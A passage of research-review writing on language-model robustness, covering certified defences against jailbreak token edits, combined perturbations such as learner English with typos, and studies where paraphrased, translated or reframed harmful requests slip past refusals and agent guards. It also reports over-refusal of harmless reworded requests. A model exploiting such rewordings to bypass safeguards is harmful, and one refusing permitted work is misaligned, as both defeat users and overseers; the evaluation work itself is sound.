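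Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a proof of that kind for Llama-3. Their program hides most of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the user's text, has the model vote on whether to refuse, and repeats this with different tokens hidden. When an attacker changes 3 of 50 tokens and the program shows 5 at a time, all three changed tokens are hidden in 72% of the votes. The attacker can then affect at most 28% of the votes, which is too few to overturn a majority of 78% or more. If the program shows 25 tokens at a time, the attacker can affect 88% of the votes and overturn any majority. The model therefore has to recognise a harmful request from a few scattered words, and Cheng and colleagues trained it to do so.

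Such a certificate depends on the number of tokens changed, not the kind of edit. Two misspellings and one synonym substitution use three tokens of the budget if each changes one token. But the proof compares texts position by position, so inserting a token near the start can count as changing almost every token after it.

The condition that Cheng and colleagues give is also too weak. If h is the probability that all the changed tokens stay hidden, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 2(1 − h), because each vote the attacker flips is taken from the winner and can go to a rival. Their condition requires a lead of only 1 − 2h. In the example with 5 visible tokens this is negative, so even a 51% majority would pass, although the attacker can affect 28% of the votes. Any certified budgets calculated this way would be too large. The measured results in the paper don't depend on the formula.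 The defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to certifying robustness to two different kinds of perturbation combined. It certifies LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether a text and an image are safe together, against an attacker who adds tokens to the text and noise to the image. The main test uses 400 memes whose text and image are each safe alone but unsafe together.

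Separate certificates for text and image provably don't combine in general, even if the random noise in the two is independent. To find the worst case, the proof uses the ratio of each noisy sample's likelihood after the attack to its likelihood before it. The attack does the most damage if the "unsafe" votes come from samples with a low ratio. With independent noise, a sample's overall ratio is its text ratio multiplied by its image ratio. Suppose the cut-off is 4. A sample with ratios of 1 for text and 3 for image is below it, and so is one with 3 and 1, but one with 3 and 3 is above it. Separate cut-offs for text and image that include the first two samples would also include the third, so the worst case has to be calculated jointly.

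The joint certificate covered slightly less than the separate ones. Smoothing only the image certified an average ℓ2 radius of 3.99, and smoothing only the text certified 3.26 added tokens. The joint certificate allowed an image radius of 3.76 with one added token, and up to 3.07 added tokens on average. These averages leave out memes that no method could certify. With three added tokens and an image radius of 0.5, the certificate covered 38% of the memes, and with five or more tokens it covered almost none.

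When the attacker could instead change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell from 1.02 tokens for text alone to 0.33 for the joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. A certificate shouldn't cover such changes, because they alter the correct answer.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. The filter flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe, and the proof shows only that the share of unsafe-looking copies stays above that threshold. This is useful if noisy copies of harmless inputs almost never look unsafe, but otherwise the filter would block many harmless inputs.

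The computation required is another obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that certificates usually need tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and studies how far developers can reduce that number. Delattre and colleagues' joint certificate used 10,000 samples and took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

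### Paraphrase, translation and reframing

None of these certificates covers free paraphrase, translation or reframing. A paraphrase of a 20-word request can change 15 words, and presenting the request as a scene in a novel can add a paragraph. Both are far beyond a budget of about three tokens. A list of permitted edits could include a hundred specific paraphrases, but the proof would not cover paraphrases outside the list.

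Smoothing over random paraphrases would not solve this by itself. The certificate for blur works because a simple rule gives the result of blurring an image twice. Certifying paraphrases in the same way would require a rule for how an attacker's wording changes the probabilities of all the random paraphrases, and no such rule exists for ordinary language.

A tester can still certify part of a combination. They could translate a request into Korean and then certify the Korean text against changes to a few tokens, which would cover that translation combined with small typing errors. Li and colleagues similarly certify a small region around each angle they check. However, Li and colleagues can also prove that these regions cover every angle in between, while certifying one Korean translation gives no guarantee about another translator's version.

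## Language models given second-language English with typing errors

No certificate covers free rewording, so testers have to measure its effect on language models by experiment. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, by Serena Liu and colleagues, uses harmless questions, so it measures how well models answer, not whether they refuse dangerous requests.

Liu and colleagues gave the models each question in four versions: standard English, learner English, standard English with typing errors, and learner English with typing errors. They tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on six benchmarks. Three have fixed correct answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The other three have free responses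 that are graded: MT-Bench (conversations), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit) and AlpacaFarm (comparisons with a reference answer).

They measure how the two changes combine with this formula:

δ = (drop from learner English + drop from typos) − combined drop

δ is the interaction defined earlier with its sign reversed, so a positive δ means subadditive harm and a negative δ means superadditive harm. It is also how much less learner English lowers the score when the text has typos. If learner English lowers the score by 10 points in clean text and by 6 points in text with typos, δ is 4 points.

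### How the two changes are made

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Trans-EnV*, 2025) built the tool that rewrites the questions. They ran a grammar checker over learners' essays to find the mistakes typical of each first language, such as missing prepositions or singular nouns used in place of plurals. A language model simplifies a question's vocabulary and then adds suitable mistakes one at a time, while a second model rejects any change that alters the meaning. Liu and colleagues used eight first languages, including Arabic and Spanish. They used only beginner-level English, partly to make the losses as large as possible.

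The typing errors come from a program in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The program replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged, so mathematics problems keep their original figures. The typo rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words, and Liu and colleagues used rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They added the errors after the rewriting, so the rewriting could not correct them.

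On average, people judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these errors to be natural, compared with about 5 for random letter changes. But those sentences mixed all three error rates, including seven errors in every ten words, which few people make.

### A combined loss smaller than the sum

LLaMA-3-8B answers 69.2% of the MMLU questions correctly in standard English. Learner English alone lowers its accuracy by 20.6 points, and severe typos alone lower it by 19.1. Together they lower it by 26.9 points, less than the 39.7-point sum of the separate losses. The difference, δ, is 12.8 points, or 0.128 as a proportion.

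Liu and colleagues attribute this to *saturation*. Once learner English has made a model miss some questions, typos can lower its score only on the questions it still gets right.

The combined input still gives the lowest score of the four. Adding typos to learner English lowers LLaMA's score by a further 6.3 points, and adding learner English to typos lowers it by a further 7.8. The combined input is the worst whenever δ is smaller than both separate losses. A subadditive result means that adding the separate losses would overestimate the damage, but the combination may still be too harmful to ignore.

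The next table shows MMLU accuracy for all four models with severe typos, averaged over the eight first languages. The last two columns are predictions for the combined condition.

| Model | Clean | Learner English | Typos | Both | Predicted, points add | Predicted, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
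| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.2% | 48.6% | 50.1% | 42.2% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

The last column shows predictions from a simple model of saturation. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and LLaMA's clean score is 44.2 points above that. Learner English leaves 53% of this margin and typos leave 57%. If the two changes affect questions independently, together they leave 53% of 57%, or about 30% of the margin, which gives a score of 38.4%. For the other three models, this rule's predictions are within a point of the measured scores. Adding log-odds gives worse predictions, which are 2 to 13 points too low.

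LLaMA does better than even this rule predicts. Both changes may make it fail the same questions, but its clean score also looks suspiciously high. That score is identical to Qwen's, and the mildest typos lower LLaMA's score by 10.5 points in standard English but only 0.9 in learner English, while the other models lose at most 2 points in either case. A clean score that is too high raises δ by the same amount, so if LLaMA's true clean score were 60%, its δ with severe typos would be about 4 points instead of 13. LLaMA could also be unusually sensitive to any typing error.

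The paper's text reports an average δ of 0.108 for ChatGPT-5.2 on MMLU, about as large as LLaMA's, but its accuracy table gives about 0.005 with severe typos and almost exactly zero on average over the three typo rates. A δ of 0.108 would mean that typos made ChatGPT-5.2 more accurate on learner English, whereas the table shows its accuracy falling at every typo rate for every first language. The text and the table agree for the other three models, so the 0.108 is probably a mistake, and ChatGPT-5.2's MMLU losses from learner English and from typos simply add.

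The mildest typo rate, one error in ten words, is closer to how people type than the higher rates are. Adding typos at this rate to learner English lowers each of the four models' scores by less than a point, so a prediction based on learner English alone would have been close to the combined score.

### An average of zero on mathematics

Effects are closest to additive on GSM8K, where the mean δ is 0.001. But the standard deviation is 0.057, so individual results often differ from the additive prediction by 5 points or more.

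How far the predictions miss seems to depend on how strong the model is. Every model loses roughly 19 to 22 points on learner English. With severe typos, the strongest models lose 5 to 7 points and the weaker ones as many as 18 or 19. Adding these gives predicted losses of 24 to 41 points, but the observed losses range only from 26 to 33. The models with the smallest predicted losses therefore probably lost slightly more than predicted, and those with the largest lost considerably less. Averaging across both groups makes the effects of learner English and typos look independent when they may not be for any particular model.

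On HellaSwag, δ is small and positive for all four models. Learner English lowers scores by 10 to 12 points, severe typos lower them by about 3, and the two together lower them by 13 to 16, depending on the learner's first language.

On MMLU and GSM8K, separate tests did predict which first languages would lower accuracy most when combined with typos. With or without typos, accuracy fell least on questions in the style of French speakers, and the drops for the styles of Arabic and Spanish speakers were among the largest. This order mostly disappears on the benchmarks that grade free responses.

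### Conversations and instructions

On MT-Bench, the two stronger models lose more under the combination than the sum of their separate losses. The mean δ is −0.208 for ChatGPT-5.2 and −0.149 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with −0.028 for LLaMA and +0.123 for Qwen. These are points on the grading scale, where clean scores range from 3.5 to 4.4, so they aren't comparable with the proportions on MMLU. Averaged over the four models, learner English lowers the score by 0.31 points and severe typos lower it by 0.36. The combination lowers it by about 0.76 instead of the predicted 0.68.

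Liu and colleagues suggest that the two changes interfere with different parts of generating a response. Under the margin model, a strong language model might instead have enough margin to handle either change alone but not both. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

Chance could also account for some of the effect. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, GPT-4o grades the responses, and the tested models ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. For each model, all 24 combinations of language and typo rate use the same clean score. If that score were 0.1 too low, all 24 δ values would be too low by the same amount, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

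The IFEval results show most clearly how a single-axis test can mislead. The first column below is the loss from learner English in otherwise clean prompts. The second is the extra loss from learner English in prompts that already have typos, calculated as the first column minus the mean δ.

| Model | Loss from learner English alone | Extra loss when typos are present |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 14.1 points | 5.7 points |
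| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 points | −3.3 points |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

Learner English alone has almost no effect on DeepSeek and harms ChatGPT the most of the four models. When the prompts also contain typos, learner English lowers DeepSeek's score slightly more than ChatGPT's. Qwen scores about 3 points higher with both changes than with typos alone, perhaps because rewriting the prompts in learner English also simplifies the vocabulary. Qwen's result contradicts the paper's statement that the combination consistently does more harm than either change alone.

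On AlpacaFarm, all four models have a slightly negative δ, from −0.008 for DeepSeek to −0.051 for ChatGPT-5.2. Learner English lowers ChatGPT's score by 6.4 points in clean prompts and by 11.5 in prompts with typos, even though severe typos alone lower it by less than one point, a drop most testers would dismiss.

Companies that test one change at a time would miss these superadditive losses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on business tasks such as summarising support cases. They varied spelling, tone, language, format and prompt order separately to isolate the effect of each. GPT-5.2 was the most robust model, yet in Liu and colleagues' results it has the largest superadditive losses on both MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ, but GPT-5.2's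 robustness to separate changes did not indicate how much it would lose when changes were combined.

### Whether the questions kept their answers

Part of the measured loss from learner English probably comes from errors in the test. Lee and colleagues asked people to check 200 rewritten texts that the second model had accepted, and the meaning had changed in about one in six. In one of their examples, the statement that a man owns twice as many cars as Robert was rewritten with the phrase "twice many car Robert". A reader can guess what that means, but other rewrites may leave out information needed for the answer.

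Lee and colleagues' own scores support this. On GSM8K in standard English, the seven models they tested scored between 91% and 96%. In beginner-level English, six of them scored between 74.9% and 76.7%, although they ranged from an open 70-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such different models are unlikely to misread the same share of questions, so around a fifth of the rewritten problems probably no longer matched the answer key. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

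Broken questions also make the combined harm look subadditive. Typos can't lower a model's score on a question it already gets wrong because the answer key is wrong. If a fifth of the learner-English questions were broken, typos that lower LLaMA's score by 19 points on the original questions could lower it by only about 15 on the rewritten ones, which would explain about 4 of the 12.8 points in its δ. Liu and colleagues do not report asking people to answer the combined questions. Having fluent readers answer a sample from all four conditions would show how much of each loss comes from the models rather than from broken questions.

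The typo results depend heavily on the program that makes the errors. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the severe rate, Gemma 3 4B solved 38.8% of mathematics problems with their realistic errors but 12.0% with random letter changes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a different kind of keyboard noise, and average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.9% to 19.1% as the noise's severity rose from 5% to 30%. With typos that harmful, saturation would probably begin much earlier, so the near-additive result on GSM8K may not hold for other kinds of typing error.

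### Stacked instructions for writing code

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked five OpenAI models to write 164 short Python functions. They varied three parts of the prompt that don't change what the function should do: the data format requested for the output (none, JSON or XML), the role given to the model (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, a request for care, or an emergency with someone's job at stake). They tested all 27 combinations and ran the resulting code to see whether it worked.

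The largest interaction was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency. If the separate effects had simply added up, 85.4% of the functions would have worked, but only 73.2% did. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a degradation of 12.2 points, which is relative to the predicted score. The plain prompt scored 73.8%, just one more working function out of 164. JSON and moderate urgency had each raised the score when used alone, by about 5 and 9 points, but these gains disappeared in the combination. A developer who tested the changes separately would have expected a large improvement, but the combined prompt did about as well as the plain one.

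The plain score may also be too low. The plain prompt contained only the unfinished function, with no request to complete it. For o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, this prompt gave 59.8%, while every prompt with at least one addition gave roughly 77% or more. With three changes, the interaction equals the combined score minus the three separate scores plus twice the plain score, so an error of 5 points in the plain score shifts the interaction by 10 points. Jadhav and colleagues left o3-mini out of the interaction analysis because its separate gains were so large that their sum would hit the ceiling. The same problem could affect GPT-4o, for which one prediction reaches 94.5%.

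The advice to prefer XML to JSON in stacked prompts is based on results from GPT-4o-mini, where the average interaction was −10.7 points with JSON and −4.6 with XML. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.1 points with JSON and −7.3 with XML. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent interaction, so testers can't assume that a combination that causes problems for one model will also cause them for its successor.

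Other work on code gives mixed results. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Random Perturbation Attacks on LLMs for Code Generation*, combined changes such as altered capitalization and extra spaces. The combinations were only marginally more effective overall than single changes against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but in some cases the changes reinforced each other. Lam (2025), in *CodeCrash*, asked 17 models to predict what code would do. Combining several changes to the code's structure lowered accuracy by more than 14 points.

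### Pairs and chains of changes to exam questions

In *AutoEvoEval*, Wu and Liu (2025) applied pairs of changes to multiple-choice history questions from MMLU and tested eight older models. They write that the combined loss is often greater than the sum of the separate losses, but on average this is true of only two of their five pairs.

| Pair of changes | Sum of separate losses | Combined loss |
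|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options, shuffled order | 6.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Irrelevant options, shuffled labels | 7.9 points | 8.6 points |
| Irrelevant options, twice | 7.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Plausible wrong options, irrelevant options | 11.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Plausible wrong options, twice | 15.0 points | 7.9 points |

In each of the three subadditive pairs, both changes add options, and a second plausible wrong option does little more to confuse a model that the first has already misled. The two superadditive pairs combine extra options with a change to their order or labels. This fits the idea that changes of different kinds compound more than changes of the same kind, though five pairs are far too few to establish it. *Brittlebench* (2026) found larger losses, up to about 45%, for some pairs of text changes on MMLU.

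Wu and Liu also combined five changes on each history question. They relabelled the options, shuffled them, inserted stray characters, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and put the options before the question. Replacing the correct option changes the answer, so this is a harder test than a combination of true perturbations. GPT-4 lost 68 points, more than the 59 points it lost in total when each change was made separately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost only 7 points, although its separate losses add up to 19. With all five changes, GPT-4 answered 15% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 78%, so most of the questions were still answerable.

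## Harmful requests paraphrased, translated and reframed separately

A safe model should refuse a harmful request whatever its *surface form* (its wording, language or framing). Most safety tests use a single form for each request, usually plain English. They measure the *unsafe-compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with usable harmful content. The measured rate is too low if the model refuses a request in plain English but answers it in Chinese.

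Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested how often a model's safety behaviour changes with the form of a request. They took 370 requests from two public safety benchmarks, covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence, and gave each to five models in the original English and in four other forms: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect framing. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

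### Controls

Zhou and colleagues prepared all 1,850 texts in advance and sent the same ones to every model, so differences between models can't come from different rewordings. Translation software produced the paraphrases, translations and mixed texts, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect framings.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each response refused the request and whether it contained usable harmful content. None of the tested models comes from the same company as the judge. To check the judge, a person labelled 185 responses without seeing its labels. Their agreement on unsafe content was κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.92 for English responses, 0.82 for Chinese ones and 0.81 for mixed-language ones.

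A reworded request can also lose its harmful intent, in which case a harmless answer doesn't show how the model handles the original. According to the judge, 94.1% of the mixed texts, 93.8% of the translations and 91.9% of the paraphrases kept the intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect framings did. These figures are approximate because no person checked them.

Language models can also answer the same text differently on different runs. To measure this, the team ran the original requests five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting that makes output vary least. DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in wording 98% of the time, but neither model gave an unsafe answer on a later run to a request it had already handled safely.

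### Small average effects and a larger union

The table shows unsafe-compliance rates for each form. The union column counts a request if any of its five forms received an unsafe answer. The last column shows what the union would be if failures were independent across forms.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect framing | Union | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
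| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 58% |

No form was consistently the most dangerous. Of the 20 comparisons with the original requests (four forms for each of five models), only 6 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Five of these were decreases in unsafe compliance. The other was an increase for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and 2 from unsafe to safe.

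The other 14 comparisons don't show that rewording had no effect. The test compares how many requests became unsafe with how many became safe, and in a typical comparison only about 26 of the 370 requests changed. With so few changes, the test reliably detects only a split of about 78% to 22% or wider.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the averages, so equal rates across languages don't show that language made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 15.1% of requests in each of the original, Chinese and mixed forms. But 20 requests that the model handled safely in the original form drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the other four forms.

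Across the five models, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in another. The share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one form was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single form, so testing each model only on its worst form would still have missed some failures. Any disagreement between the forms will usually produce such a gap, so its size is more informative than its statistical significance. The gap was 12 requests for GPT-4o-mini and 48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

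The choice of measure also affects which model looks safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4 points safer than DeepSeek-V3 on requests in their original form, but it was the least safe of the five models by the union measure.

### Why the forms overlap

If five forms each made a model fail on a random 10% of requests, a request would have a 59% chance of being safe in all five (0.9⁵), so 41% of requests would fail in at least one. The same calculation with the measured rates gives 26% for GPT-4o, 58% for DeepSeek-V3, and values in between for the other models. The actual shares were much smaller, from 12.4% to 27.8%, because different forms often made a model fail on the same requests.

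The amount of overlap differs between models. Requests that failed in at least one of the five forms failed in an average of 3.4 forms on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing one form picked at random would therefore reveal 68% of these requests on Flash but only 37% on Pro. Averaged over the five models, testing one form reveals 53% and testing three reveals 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of five forms, because a sixth could add new failures and lower the share revealed by any three of the current forms.

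Zhou and colleagues also use the independence calculation to argue that the union isn't high merely because each request had five chances to fail, but this argument is weak. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to some requests about half the time, whatever their wording, and never to the rest. Five runs of the identical text would then produce a union above the single-run rate but below the independent prediction, as the five forms did. The repeated runs at temperature 0 are better evidence because they directly measure how much five chances add when the wording stays the same.

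Zhou and colleagues did not combine two forms, such as an indirect framing in Chinese, so their results cover the union of the separate forms, not combinations of them. For DeepSeek-V3, using Chinese raised unsafe compliance by 1.1 points and indirect framing lowered it by 12.1. Adding the two effects predicts about 8% for the combination, but the true figure could be higher or lower. A few other experiments have combined two of these types of perturbation.

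### How much of the gap could be measurement error

The repeated runs covered only two of the five models, and neither was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. Other models can be less stable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 unchanged harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels across five runs, about the same range as the 5% to 13% that Zhou and colleagues attribute to rewording. The two ranges aren't directly comparable. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full compliance), so a change of label need not mean that a safe response became unsafe, and some of the changes came from the judge rather than the model. Repeating the original requests on the three remaining models would take little work and would show how often their labels change without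 rewording.

At higher temperatures, repetition alone can expose far more failures than the five forms did. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 unchanged requests, which raised the number of requests with at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such requests rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. A union of failures across forms therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the temperature.

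Judge errors can also distort unions, because one false alarm on any form of a request makes the whole request count as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an extreme case with 50 requests and 100 responses to each. The share of requests with at least one apparent failure was 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the judge, while manual inspection found about 42%.

Zhou and colleagues' judge seems much more reliable than that. GPT-4o rejudged 250 of the responses and agreed with it on 95.2%, but one judge labelled 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, which implies that they agreed on only 14 unsafe ones. Random errors probably explain little of the union, since the judge also labelled the repeated runs and found no new failures there. Errors that depend on the form are harder to rule out. For example, it may be more difficult to tell whether a response in mixed Chinese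 and English is usable.

The wording of the judge's instructions can affect the measured rate of harmful responses more than the surface form of the request does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge model. Across these versions, the measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The absolute rates in the table above are therefore uncertain. Comparisons between forms of request are more reliable, because Zhou and colleagues used the same instructions for all of them.

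The team cut off every response at 256 tokens, which could end an answer before it reached any usable content. This may have distorted the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro in particular. When requests were in Chinese, its refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its unsafe-compliance rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. The share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 14% to about a third. If the limit hid harmful content in some forms but not in others, the results would overstate the disagreement between forms and understate the union, because some failures would not be counted.

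Rewordings that lost the original intent contribute little to the union. Counting only those that kept it lowers the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9% and leaves the unions for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 unchanged. Lost intent may explain more of the apparent safety of indirect framing, which often softened a request into an abstract question. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe-compliance rate fell by 12 percentage points under indirect framing. If the requests that lost their intent were otherwise typical, they would account for about 3 of those points. The rest could be a real protective effect, or it could be related to DeepSeek-V3 having written the framings itself.

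### Languages that help one model and hurt another

Larger studies also find that the effect of translation depends on the model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, though they are not all independent cases because the same models appear at several sampling settings. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT models instead fit the pattern found in earlier work, in which safety was usually worse in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese.

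A model could look safe because it failed to understand the request, but Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in only 2.2% of the Grok responses they checked. Their statistical model accounted for the safety of each AI model, the difficulty of each request and the overall effect of each language. Some requests were still unexpectedly hard to handle safely in particular languages, and translation quality explained only about 1% of this remaining variation. Similarly, the union in Zhou and colleagues' data grows because which form is dangerous depends on the request.

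Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that some newer open models complied with harmful requests at very different rates in English and in translation, but not always in the same direction. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in the original English but with 13.7% of the translated versions, averaged over languages. Llama-3.3-70B's compliance fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Olmo therefore ranks as far safer than Llama on the English requests, but the order reverses on the translated ones. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B complied with at most 0.5% of requests in both cases. The translated versions also varied the wording and some details, so these differences don't come from language alone.

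### Harmless requests that models refuse after rewording

Rewording can also cause *over-refusal*, where a model refuses a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewording to 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The table compares new refusals, where a model answered the original harmless request but refused it in some other form, with the new failures on harmful requests.

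| Model | Harmful requests newly answered unsafely | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

The two sets of requests cover different topics, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that rewording makes refusals less predictable in general, not just weaker. A developer who looked only at the first column might make the model refuse more, which could worsen the results in the second.

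Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar trade-off. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models they tested, refused 31.8% of the harmless requests in one of their two test sets. Some of those requests may have been mislabeled, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones.

A model's overall refusal rate may not show how consistently it treats paraphrases. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B on about 10,000 harmless prompts, made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Each model refused just under 4.7%. By the paper's measure, however, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

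This contrast is smaller than it looks. Each refusal gets a score for how much the model's internal signals differ between the refused prompt and the five most similar prompts it accepted. The average score was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so the 0.75 cut-off for a strong contradiction is close to Mistral's average but far out in the tail of Qwen's scores. The five similar prompts also may not be paraphrases of the refused one. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can miss refusals worded differently. A simpler and more convincing measure would be the share of paraphrase sets in which a model refuses some versions and answers others. For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues report shares of between 15% and 18% for the GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

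### Whether stability under paraphrase predicts stability under translation

A test of one kind of rewording would be more informative if models that are stable under that kind were usually stable under others. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) offers some evidence that they are. On ordinary capability benchmarks, different types of prompt change had small and largely interchangeable effects. This might not hold for safety decisions, and a study of guard models allows a direct comparison of paraphrase and translation.

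Guard models screen the inputs, outputs or actions of other AI systems. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that allow or block an AI agent's next action, such as sending an email or making a payment. For each decision, a guard reads the user's instruction, what the agent has done so far and the proposed action. The benchmark has 1,220 such decisions, based on 58 instructions.

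The researchers reworded only the user's instruction, so the correct verdict stayed the same. They used six English rewordings, including typing errors and a human-written paraphrase, and translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. As a placebo, they changed only the instruction's spacing. Some guards still changed their verdicts, one of them in 12.7% of cases. Subtracting this placebo rate from each guard's rate of changed verdicts under the other conditions leaves the changes that the rewording probably caused.

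The next table shows these adjusted rates for ten of the guards. Other researchers trained the last four to judge agents, and the rest are general-purpose models.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by English rewording | Verdicts changed by translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.5 | 2.2 |
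| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Safiron | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 7.7 |

Rewording requests in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 points more than the placebo did, and translating them by at most 3.9 points more. The specialised guards were more sensitive to both, with maximums of 3.5 points for rewording and 7.7 points for translation. ShieldAgent's figure reached 10.5 points in Swahili.

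The guards rank in a similar order under English rewording and under translation, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 across the 16 guards that have usable results for both. Part of this agreement is artificial, because both columns subtract the same placebo rate, and an error in that rate would shift them in the same direction. Still, a developer who tested only English rewordings would probably have identified ShieldAgent and AgentDoG as the most sensitive guards.

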